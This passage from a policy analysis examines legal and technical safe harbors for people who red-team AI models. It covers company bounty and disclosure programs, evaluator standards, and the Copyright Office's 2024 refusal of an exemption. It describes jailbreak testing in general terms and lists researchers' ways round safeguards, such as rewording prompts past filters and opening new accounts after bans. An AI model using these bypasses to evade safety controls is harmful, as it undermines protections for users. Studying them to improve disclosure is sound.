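The institute and the council had both sought government action. The letter was addressed to the companies, even though Facebook had turned down a similar request. A company can change its terms much faster than Congress can pass a law, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also saw voluntary programs as a way for companies to practice fixing reported flaws.

### The legal safe harbor

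Under the draft, a company would promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the rules of engagement, the conditions a tester must meet to be protected. The word "threaten" matters because a lawyer's letter alone can end a project. The Knight Institute observed that researchers had some good arguments against Facebook's terms, but few could risk making them in court.

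The company would also give up any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against testers who circumvent the measures that protect its service. It is doubtful that a chatbot's refusals count as such a measure, but with this promise testers would not risk a lawsuit from the company over the question.

The company would also treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. This probably protects researchers more than just a promise not to sue, because a company that has authorized the access loses most of its claim. The authorization might also help researchers qualify for the copyright exemption for security research, which can depend on such permission.

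Under the third commitment, the company would waive any part of its terms of service or usage policy that prohibits the research, but only for the purpose of that research. A tester could therefore ask for forbidden outputs to see whether the model produces them, but could not sell them. Without this waiver, the tester would still be in breach of contract, and the company would have a stated ground for closing the account.

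If someone else sued the tester, the company would take steps to make known that the research was done in good faith. For instance, a film studio might sue a tester who published copied frames. The AI company could not stop that suit, but its statement might help the tester's defense. This is the vaguest of the four because the draft does not say what the steps would be.

### The technical safe harbor

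A company could keep all of these promises and still lock the tester out. The technical safe harbor is meant to prevent this, but it would commit the company only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. Penalties include slowing an account as well as suspending it. The qualification is probably realistic, since automated systems may act against an account before any employee has looked at it.

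The company would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that it "may be against the interests of our company". Southen needed this promise most, but it would be hard to enforce, because a company that dislikes a finding can usually cite some other rule that the tester broke.

The remaining commitments are procedural, which makes them easier to check. The company would run an access program in which independent reviewers assess research proposals openly and on time. It would offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse, and reinstate accounts it had penalized for good-faith research. The draft does not include refunds or compensation for work lost during a restriction.

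### What testers would owe in return

Testers would have to stay within systems the company lists as open to testing, but could investigate any behavior there, including behavior that the usage policy forbids. This scope is much broader than that of most security programs at the time.

Testers would have to report what they found promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would be illegal. They could not disrupt the service, make it worse for other users or destroy data. They could not deliberately look at other people's data, and if they came across any by accident, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

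Longpre (2024) argued in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that such rules are verifiable and have worked in software security for decades. Some are easy to verify because emails are dated and a company's logs contain the prompts. It is harder to show that a tester kept no copy of a leaked conversation.

The duty to notify the company before publishing comes from security practice and is not in the Knight Institute's proposal. A journalist covered by the 2022 bill could investigate Facebook and publish without telling the company. Under the 2024 draft, a journalist who tests a chatbot for a story might have to give the company 90 days' notice. That delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which strangers could copy the next day, but less sense for evidence of bias, which users may want at once. The draft's reporting duty applies to "vulnerabilities", a word Longpre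 and colleagues use loosely, so it is unclear whether it would cover findings of bias.

### Who judges good faith

Both proposals base protection mainly on what the tester did, which someone judges afterward. The Knight Institute argued for protecting projects instead of credentialed people because much useful research comes from people without formal credentials. It also argued that "journalist" is hard to define, that a government or platform with the power to define it could exclude its critics, and that a narrow legal definition might conflict with the First Amendment. Anyone could therefore rely on its safe harbor, but a person sued by a platform would have to prove in court that the project met the conditions.

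This arrangement fails if the company itself decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In early 2024 both Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues called removing this clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

A researcher may follow every rule, report a serious fault and wait 90 days before publishing, but if the paper is embarrassing, a company with sole discretion can decide that the researcher was acting in bad faith all along and withdraw its protection. The company may never do so, and a court might refuse to uphold an obviously dishonest decision. But researchers have to decide whether to start testing long before they learn how the company will react, and the promise gives the least assurance to those whose findings the company will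 dislike.

Without the clause, the company still writes the rules, but a court decides whether the tester followed them. The company could still narrow the protection by listing few systems as open to testing, but it would have to do so publicly and in advance. By February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) cited only Meta for the clause.

Judging conduct afterward works for lawsuits, which follow the research, but less well for decisions about accounts. When a company's systems detect someone asking for dangerous material, the company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to let that person continue. The technical safe harbor therefore needs another way to identify researchers, and the proposal includes two.

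### Review before testing and review after suspension

In the first, universities, government bodies or nonprofits would decide in advance who gets protected access. Each partner organization would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify a program connecting to a model, and could give access to researchers it trusted. The company could trace any misuse to the partner, which would be responsible for it.

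Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that already distributes AI companies' computing credits to researchers. They also pointed to a project in which the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary between outside academics and Meta's user data.

The other approach leaves access as it is and lets suspended testers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The company would publish its criteria and the outcomes, so outsiders could see whether it kept rejecting appeals from its critics.

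The paper's appendix sketches a process that combines registration with appeals. Before testing, researchers would register their names, API key, institution, timeline and any sensitive topics they intended to explore. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. For a registered account, they would check whether it belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the forbidden requests matched the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing too early. The company could still suspend a researcher who passed these checks if it had doubts, but it would then have to contact the institution and explain why. The appeal would follow documented criteria and a fixed timetable, perhaps 30 days, and the company could ask a head of department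 whether the institution stood by the work.

### A tester without an institution

Suppose a freelance translator notices that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to hide an eating disorder, but does so in Hausa. This kind of flaw is realistic, since one of the 23 authors, Zheng-Xin Yong, had helped show that prompts in languages with little training data could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Over three days the translator tries 60 versions of the question, all of which violate the usage policy, and sends the results to the address in the company's disclosure policy. On the fourth day the company suspends the translator's account.

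The legal safe harbor works well here. The company could not sue, because the translator tested a listed system, reported promptly and touched nobody else's data. The 60 prompts would not breach the contract either, because the company has waived the relevant terms. The translator must keep the details confidential for 90 days but can then publish them.

The technical safe harbor is less reliable. Under the general commitment, the translator can appeal and should get the account back, because the conduct was proper. Under the sketch in the appendix, the company can suspend the account because the translator did not register, and the appeal is described only for people who did. Even if the translator had registered, staff would first check for affiliation with a recognized institution, and the translator would have no head of department to vouch for the work.

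So the translator's conduct would be enough to prevent a lawsuit but perhaps not to keep the account, and losing the account is more likely than being sued. The translator could look for a sponsor. Longpre and colleagues suggest recognizing some nonprofits as well as universities, including Masakhane, which works on African languages. A Hausa translator might get its support, but someone who found the same flaw in a language without such an organization might have nowhere to apply.

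Southen would have had similar trouble, because he had no institution and published his results as he went along instead of reporting them and waiting. Midjourney could have argued that he failed on both counts, although he is a co-author of the proposal. The appendix is only a sketch, and a company could add a route for independent testers with a record of careful reports. But the 2025 brief by Klyman and colleagues describes the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers", which moves further from the principle that anyone who follows the rules is protected.

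### Malicious users, the cost of review and the choice of partners

Companies may worry that malicious users would hide behind the safe harbors. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protections cover only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. A person who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to report the method to the company and wait 90 days. This is a strong answer for the legal safe harbor, because a company that discovers abuse can still sue. It is weaker for accounts, since someone can misuse a restored account before anyone establishes their intent.

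Klyman and colleagues went further in their 2024 memo, claiming that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and secrecy is a poor defense. This is a good argument for finding and repairing flaws, but it overstates the case, because a tester who collects working instructions for a biological weapon has created something that could leak. The risk may well be worth taking when the tester is careful. Longpre and colleagues were more cautious in their appendix, saying that the trade-offs needed more empirical study and that they had not yet engaged enough with counterarguments.

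Facebook raised a similar objection in 2018, and the Knight Institute replied that the law already separates good uses of sensitive material from bad ones. Its main example was medical research, for which US law sometimes allows access to health records without the patient's consent. But a hospital usually needs a review board's approval before it releases records that way, so the example is a better precedent for review in advance than for judging conduct afterward.

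Another concern is how much work review would take. Longpre said in the October talk that the letter had asked for "an easy lift". This is plausible for the legal promises, which take a few paragraphs of text. Appeals would take more work because someone has to read the prompts, the report and the tester's explanation, and some company access programs were already struggling with their applications. The authors expect partner organizations to do much of this work in exchange for wider access, but they don't estimate how much there would be. The partners would also take on the risk. A university responsible for every misuse of its keys might approve fewer projects than the company would have, particularly on subjects such as weapons or child abuse.

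The choice of partners could bring back the favoritism that the letter criticized. Longpre and colleagues concede that pre-review would be severely limited if companies picked only a few partners or left out critical organizations. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource help choose the partners and that these include foreign universities and nonprofits. Companies would then have less control over the choice, but they would keep some because the program depends partly on credits they donate.

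The Knight Institute describes Social Science One, a partnership meant to give vetted academics access to Facebook data. The first data took almost two years to arrive, and Facebook later admitted that the data contained major errors. Facebook also broke up the team behind CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, after journalists used it for unfavorable stories. The Michigan project shows that an intermediary can work, but a company that can withdraw its cooperation still has a good deal of power over which studies happen.

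### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up its own claims, but it cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that generating some material, especially certain images and videos, is a crime in some jurisdictions whatever the reason. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime if it does. Because no company policy can remove this risk, they recommended that governments issue guidance or create their own safe harbors. In April 2024 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, sent the Justice Department its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, which asked for a policy covering AI testers. The Knight Institute's bill for social media covered criminal liability from the start, which only legislation can do reliably.

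The proposals are also based on US law. A tester in Germany or India who uses an American model could face local laws that the draft commitments do not mention, and the authors left this issue for later work.

The other limit was companies' willingness to adopt safe harbors. OpenAI had already widened its own, but several other companies held out. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies supported the idea, but many legal teams were wary of promising anything the law did not require. Multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. By February 2025, the policy brief called for laws mandating safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

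## Safe harbors that companies and evaluators have adopted since

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, and before the letter was public, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to the work that its safe harbor protects. Longpre and colleagues noted that the scope was still ambiguous, and the word "academic" is one likely reason. If it describes the research, the safe harbor could protect a freelance translator who tests a chatbot in Hausa, but if it describes the researcher, only people at universities are protected, which excludes independent artists like Southen.

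Other developers were slow to follow. Nearly a year after the letter, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party testing, and that company policies often discouraged such testing. The bug-bounty industry made the next attempt at a general standard.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne runs disclosure programs for other companies and supplies legal wording that they can adopt. Its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, protects security research. On January 20, 2026, it introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can adopt with or without the older one. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the Justice Department's 2022 promise had reassured security researchers but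 "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and Cohen thought that without such guidance, industry should do the groundwork itself.

The 2022 text uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith almost word for word, so it leaves the same gap for AI, which the new text is meant to fill. HackerOne's guide to the two safe harbors gives examples of what the new text covers, "such as probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues". The guide also mentions an emerging consensus that AI research deserves broad protection "even if it does not constitute traditional security research". Someone who finds that an image generator draws every doctor as a man has been probing model behavior, so the new text appears to protect tests for flaws unrelated to security. HackerOne lists the 2024 memo by Klyman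 and colleagues among the recommendations the new text aligns with.

A company that adopts the text agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also gives testers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service and supports them if someone else sues over the research. These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 draft.

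HackerOne's guide also addresses the clause that Longpre and colleagues most wanted to remove, which gives the company "final and sole discretion" over good faith. Under the guide, the company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, but should try to reach agreement with the tester, and both should look to common practice if they can't agree. The guide names no one to settle disputes, so if they still disagree, the matter would presumably go to court or stay unresolved. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively because it later disagrees with the tester, unless there is clear evidence of bad faith. Protection should apply by default from the start of the research. Some programs have instead tied it to terms that a tester accepts when sending the report, which leaves it unclear whether the testing itself is protected.

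HackerOne also gives cautious legal departments a reason to sign. Some privacy laws require companies to report data breaches, and it is often unclear whether a researcher's access to personal data counts as a breach. A clear statement that the company authorized the access may help show that it doesn't.

HackerOne's announcement and guide include no technical safe harbor, meaning a promise to keep a tester's account open or to restore it on appeal. The exemption from the terms of service helps a little because it removes a company's most obvious ground for a ban. However, a company could still close an account on suspicion and never reconsider.

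It also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For example, an airline that builds its customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model can promise not to sue someone who tests the chatbot, but it probably can't make that promise on OpenAI's behalf. Adoption doesn't change a program's scope either, so a company can display the badge even if its program covers its website but not its chatbot.

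Testers could also break rules on automation. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, examined 590 programs visible to a researcher's account. It found that 131 prohibited automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 did not mention it and only two explicitly allowed it. The counts are rough because the audit sorted the policies by searching for words like "scanner", and the companies probably had website scanners in mind. But someone who uses a program to send a chatbot 10,000 prompts could break such a rule, and the safe harbor is unclear about what happens then.

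It is hard to tell which organizations have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters, although it listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among its customers. pwnkit counted 171 programs, or 29%, with the older security safe harbor, but published no figure for the AI one. Adoption of the AI safe harbor was probably lower, because HackerOne switches on the security one by default for new programs, while companies have to choose the AI one. Once a company has chosen it, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. Testers can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for a badge on its program page.

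### What the large developers promise

HackerOne offers its safe harbor text only to its customers. OpenAI runs its safety bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, and Anthropic has its own disclosure policy. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release.

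The two companies have four programs that accept more than ordinary security bugs:

| Program | What it accepts | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Serious abuse and safety risks | Anyone | Same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with additions |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Jailbreaks related to biological weapons | Accepted applicants | Nondisclosure agreement on all prompts, outputs, findings and messages |
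| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Anyone | No nondisclosure agreement; publication once the timing is coordinated |

OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened on March 25, 2026, is the broadest of these. It takes reports about "meaningful abuse and safety risks", including problems that are not security vulnerabilities. This matters because OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and refers testers to other channels. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty particularly encourages tests of products that act on a user's behalf, such as the Codex coding agent. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct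 path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

That condition suits flaws that resemble software bugs. The translator found a chatbot that explains in Hausa how to hide an eating disorder, which opens a direct path to harm. But the remedy may be better safety training in Hausa and dozens of other languages, which is hardly a discrete step. Evidence that a chatbot gives worse answers to one ethnic group would probably fail the same condition, and perhaps the first one too.

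Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from whatever vulnerability disclosure programs they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found that a user can mark a response as unsafe but gets no acknowledgment and cannot describe the method that produced it. A separate form for illegal content comes with a warning that Google may do nothing.

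xAI sends model issues to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Only an automated reply came back. This is one report, more than a year ago, and xAI may have acted on it without replying. But the sender had no way to know, and the next person with a similar finding might just post it online.

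GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also limits its safe harbor to security research. Within that limit, it promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. The 2024 draft protected only testers who complied with the rules, while GitHub also protects those who break one by honest mistake. Its promise not to notify law enforcement also reduces a risk that the draft left to governments to address. GitHub's terms don't apply to Microsoft's other AI products.

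A safe harbor usually protects research that a program invites, so a tester whose flaw is out of scope gets no reward and may have no legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates the developers' usage policies, and that safe harbors may not clearly apply when the security channels exclude jailbreaks. At several large developers, the translator would still depend on the company's goodwill.

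The companies also define good faith narrowly. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which covers testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, wording as narrow as the "solely" that EFF criticized in the Justice Department's policy. Anthropic's policy also limits testers to the steps "minimally required to reasonably prove" that the vulnerability exists. It seems to have been written with leaks in mind, since one leaked conversation proves a leak. To show that a chatbot fails one user in 5,000, a tester has to keep going long after the first failure.

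Meta still claimed the sole right to judge good faith in early 2025, though Anthropic may have removed its own clause by then.

None of the four programs in the table is mainly about accounts. An invitation presumably permits testers to break the usage policy within the program, so accepted applicants are safer than other testers. But OpenAI requires applicants to its biology bounty to have a ChatGPT account already, which could shut out someone whose earlier tests led to a ban. OpenAI also asks for their affiliation and selects participants itself, whereas the 2024 draft had called for independent review.

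### The price of an invitation

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, testers must keep a flaw confidential only for a limited time. Anthropic's general policy follows this tradition. It asks testers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, but it supports their "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing. The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks have much stricter confidentiality terms. OpenAI's agreement covers everything from the prompts to the correspondence, and Anthropic's covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company gives express consent.

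Some secrecy is justified. A prompt that extracts weapons instructions is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and the instructions stay dangerous afterward. But these dangers don't explain why a tester can't write, a year after the repair, that the safeguards failed and the company took four months to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the confidentiality agreements protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

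The agreements also complicate the disclosure of flaws that transfer between models. A universal jailbreak found in OpenAI's model may work on Google's too, but it's unclear whether a tester who has signed OpenAI's agreement may warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want explicit exceptions for warning other affected companies and for telling governments.

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program already has the first of these exceptions. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a nondisclosure agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities days after its launch, and in their account Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process. That is plausible, though the type of material could explain part of the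 difference, since a jailbreak for hacking help loses much of its value once the developer blocks it, while a recipe for a pathogen doesn't. The program shows that a developer can run a jailbreak channel without requiring testers to keep their findings secret permanently.

### Which of the 2024 commitments caught on

Legal promises for security research are now common. HackerOne's two texts and GitHub's terms contain most of the 2024 draft's legal commitments, including the limited waiver of the terms of service. HackerOne's standard wording now includes support for researchers against lawsuits by others. Publication after a delay is also normal, at least for security vulnerabilities.

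The same legal promises are much rarer for research into other flaws. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some of that research in 2024, and HackerOne has written safe harbor wording for the rest, but it's unclear how many companies use it. HackerOne's guide includes wording for shared judgment of good faith, which a large developer could copy.

Commitments on accounts remain the rarest. Some companies had appeals before the letter, but a promise to reinstate testers is hard to find in any of these programs, as is independent review of who gets access. These priorities are roughly the reverse of what testers need, but they are understandable. Companies would rarely sue testers anyway, so they give up little by promising not to, whereas a promise on accounts would restrict the staff who deal with real abuse every day.

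### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own conditions

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of professional evaluators that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, also published a standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The evaluators it covers often work under an agreement with the developer, which the translator and Southen never had.

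*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard's main requirements. An evaluator needs enough access to the model (at least open-ended queries, and ideally the internals), enough computing power to explore, and enough time. The evaluator must also control the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says it applies this last requirement by sending the developer a report before publication. The developer can mark confidential business information for removal but cannot remove unfavorable results. SecureBio itself withholds anything that could help someone make a weapon. This leaves it far freer to publish than a participant in either weapons bounty, although it handles equally dangerous material.

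AEF-1 binds evaluators, so a developer that dislikes its terms can reject them. It also does little for a tester who has lost an account, since, as Adan and colleagues observe, it assumes the evaluator already has access. Their study of 12 African evaluation projects found that teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power or model access never reached more than partial independence.

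Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a different criticism of the standard, arguing that it lets evaluators call themselves independent too easily. The standard's checklist asks whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, which misses recent jobs and pending offers. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by the nonprofit METR, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer was "No". Medical journals commonly require authors to disclose interests from the previous few years. The criticism is fair, and a longer question would easily fix the problem.

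The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, whatever the checklist covers. Account bans are effective against outside testers because those testers also depend on continued access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, asks for protections for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These include protection from "retaliatory litigation", funding that continues after an unflattering report, and limits on nondisclosure agreements. The letter would let companies redact findings only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or privacy. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise recommends that contracts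 with such evaluators include legal protections and a safe harbor.

### Transluce's two kinds of notice

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws, and developers can count on advance notice only for the security vulnerabilities.

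Transluce defines a security vulnerability more broadly than the security industry does. To qualify, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also have a specific, feasible fix, and malicious people must be able to use it soon to cause concrete harm. Most ordinary security bugs qualify, as do a few of the worst weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, though it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a real effort. If the flaw seems transferable, Transluce may also warn other developers.

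Everything else is a behavioral flaw, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech or harmful responses to people in mental distress. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

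A disclosure delay keeps a method from attackers until a patch is ready. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user's delusions, there is usually no attacker, and the harm happens in ordinary conversations. A sixty-day delay would leave users exposed and unaware, while publication would let them or their families choose another product. And if the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, the developer has no patch to prepare.

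One objection is that the developer loses time to fix the flaw. It may learn of the problem on the same day as the press and rush out a change that makes the model worse in other ways. It also loses the chance to point out a mistake in the test before the results are public. The objection is strongest when a quick fix was available, but outsiders can't always tell whether one was. Google says that fixing model content takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Transluce could ask the developer how long a repair would take, but that would give the developer notice.

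Some cases will also be hard to sort. Hate speech and extremism are on the behavioral list, but some people deliberately try to make chatbots produce propaganda, and a published method would help them. Transluce can withhold dangerous details in such cases, and its third question covers malicious use. Still, the evaluator alone makes these decisions, much as companies alone once judged testers' good faith. The consequences are milder, because a developer that gets no warning still has its product and can turn to its lawyers.

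Transluce is least free to disclose flaws when it has the most access. When it works under a nondisclosure agreement, the agreement can override its disclosure policy, and Transluce promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

The policy also gives developers a reason to adopt safe harbors. Transluce may withhold its 60 days' advance notice, even of a security vulnerability, from a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. The pressure is modest, because one nonprofit can find only a limited number of flaws, and withholding notice could hurt the developer's users as well as the developer.

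## Protection by law

Because a company's safe harbor can't bind prosecutors or other companies, several groups have asked governments to protect AI testers directly. Testers have gained little protection in the United States so far. In October 2024, the Copyright Office refused to exempt their research from a copyright law, and new state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) impose duties on developers but don't protect testers. The UK has created a way to protect people who test whether a model will produce illegal sexual images, but only if a minister authorizes them.

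### The petition to exempt AI research from a copyright law

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing access controls. Anyone can propose an exemption, and supporters and opponents submit evidence and argue at hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lasts three years. Petitioners must show that the ban hampers otherwise lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within the next three years. The Register recommends an exemption only if "the preponderance of the evidence" supports it, according to the Federal Register (2024), so evenly balanced evidence is not enough.

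In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to get around access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", but he proposed no legal wording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy took up the request and expanded it to cover research into other unwanted outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not cover such tests.

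A group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre supported the council's draft but wanted it to say "trustworthiness" research instead of "alignment" research, because the term is broader and more common. Their reply described restrictions that testers face on AI platforms, such as accounts that the company can revoke, limits on how fast a user can send requests, filters on prompts and answers, and training that makes a model refuse. They wrote that testers often have to get past these, for example by adding text to a prompt so that it no longer triggers a filter. A suspended tester might open another account with a different credit card and phone number, or borrow a colleague's. The academics described the platforms' restrictions only as examples of what "could theoretically amount to" access controls.

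They also said that losing an account may by itself deter researchers who need it for other work, and that possible liability under section 1201 makes this worse.

The opponents included an association of app makers and the two organizations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They thought the proposal was far too broad. A lawyer for a coalition called Joint Creators II said it covered "any computer under the sun", and the disc organizations worried about Blu-ray players with AI features. The opponents also objected that the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to break. They thought the real obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive. They also considered the request premature while Congress and federal agencies were still working on AI rules.

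The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner both gave the researchers some support by writing to the Office about the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. She thought that if a company did have a copyright claim against a tester, all four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the tester. But the researchers also had to prove causation, meaning that they could do their work if section 1201 did not apply. The U.S. Copyright Office found that they had not proved this.

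She first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies host on their own servers, because almost all the evidence concerned such systems. Researchers who had downloaded open models such as Llama 2 reported no obstacles, and they favored such models partly because nobody could close their accounts.

The supporters' draft kept the security exemption's limits on devices and permission, so it would not have helped the people they were describing, third-party testers of hosted chatbots. A tester who has the company's permission doesn't need an exemption. Perlmutter considered unauthorized testing anyway, and examined accounts, rate limits and safeguards separately.

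An account login is an access control, and hacking past one could violate section 1201. The researchers, however, described logging in with a valid password on an account opened after a ban or used in breach of the terms. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password, even without permission, is not circumvention because the user has not disabled or bypassed the login system. On this view, Southen did not violate section 1201 by opening new accounts after Midjourney banned him. Perlmutter said the conduct fell outside the statute but added that she was not approving it.

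Rate limits make users slow down, whereas access controls require some kind of key. Users usually deal with a limit by waiting longer after each error message, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to program this. The Register considered that closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. Researchers could also keep switching internet addresses, but she doubted that this was circumvention either. She cited a 2016 decision in which the court found that a website's block on certain internet providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

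The safeguards were the hardest part of the case and mattered most to safety testers. Companies filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions to the user's text, and train models to refuse. The Register found that none of these works like a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through a filter and produce an answer that gets through too. The Hacking Policy Council had cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. A system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the tester has not disabled anything. Even the seemingly random strings that some researchers attach to forbidden requests might not bypass a model's training any more than clever wording does.

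The evidence of harm did not persuade Perlmutter either. The council had cited *Masterkey*, a jailbreak study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that account controls hamper research. But *Masterkey* did not say that the researchers would have evaded the controls if section 1201 had allowed it, and it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Midjourney had banned Southen's accounts, but he opened more and finished the project, and nothing showed that the company had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. Longpre and colleagues had written that suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars. Perlmutter replied that they gave no source and did not compare the sum with a typical research budget.

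The researchers had also said that section 1201 had a chilling effect, but named no project that anyone had dropped because of it. The Register did not require evidence of lawsuits or threatening letters. She did give weight to the lack of examples, because she doubted that a claim under the section would succeed and so saw little reason for anyone to fear one.

Her main conclusion was that the companies restrict the research through control of their own platforms, regardless of section 1201. She quoted Longpre and colleagues, who wrote that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

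She was probably right about that, because the researchers' strongest evidence was about closed accounts, which an exemption would not have reopened. Her demand for examples is more debatable. Researchers who face a ban, a contract claim and possible liability under several statutes may abandon a project without knowing which risk made them stop, and abandoned projects are rarely written up. But people who want an exemption bear the burden of proof in the rulemaking, and they had offered only general statements when they needed at least one documented case.

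### The dispute over hidden prompts

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers. It agreed with the Register that opening new accounts and evading rate limits were unlikely to count as circumvention, but it thought one kind of jailbreak did count.

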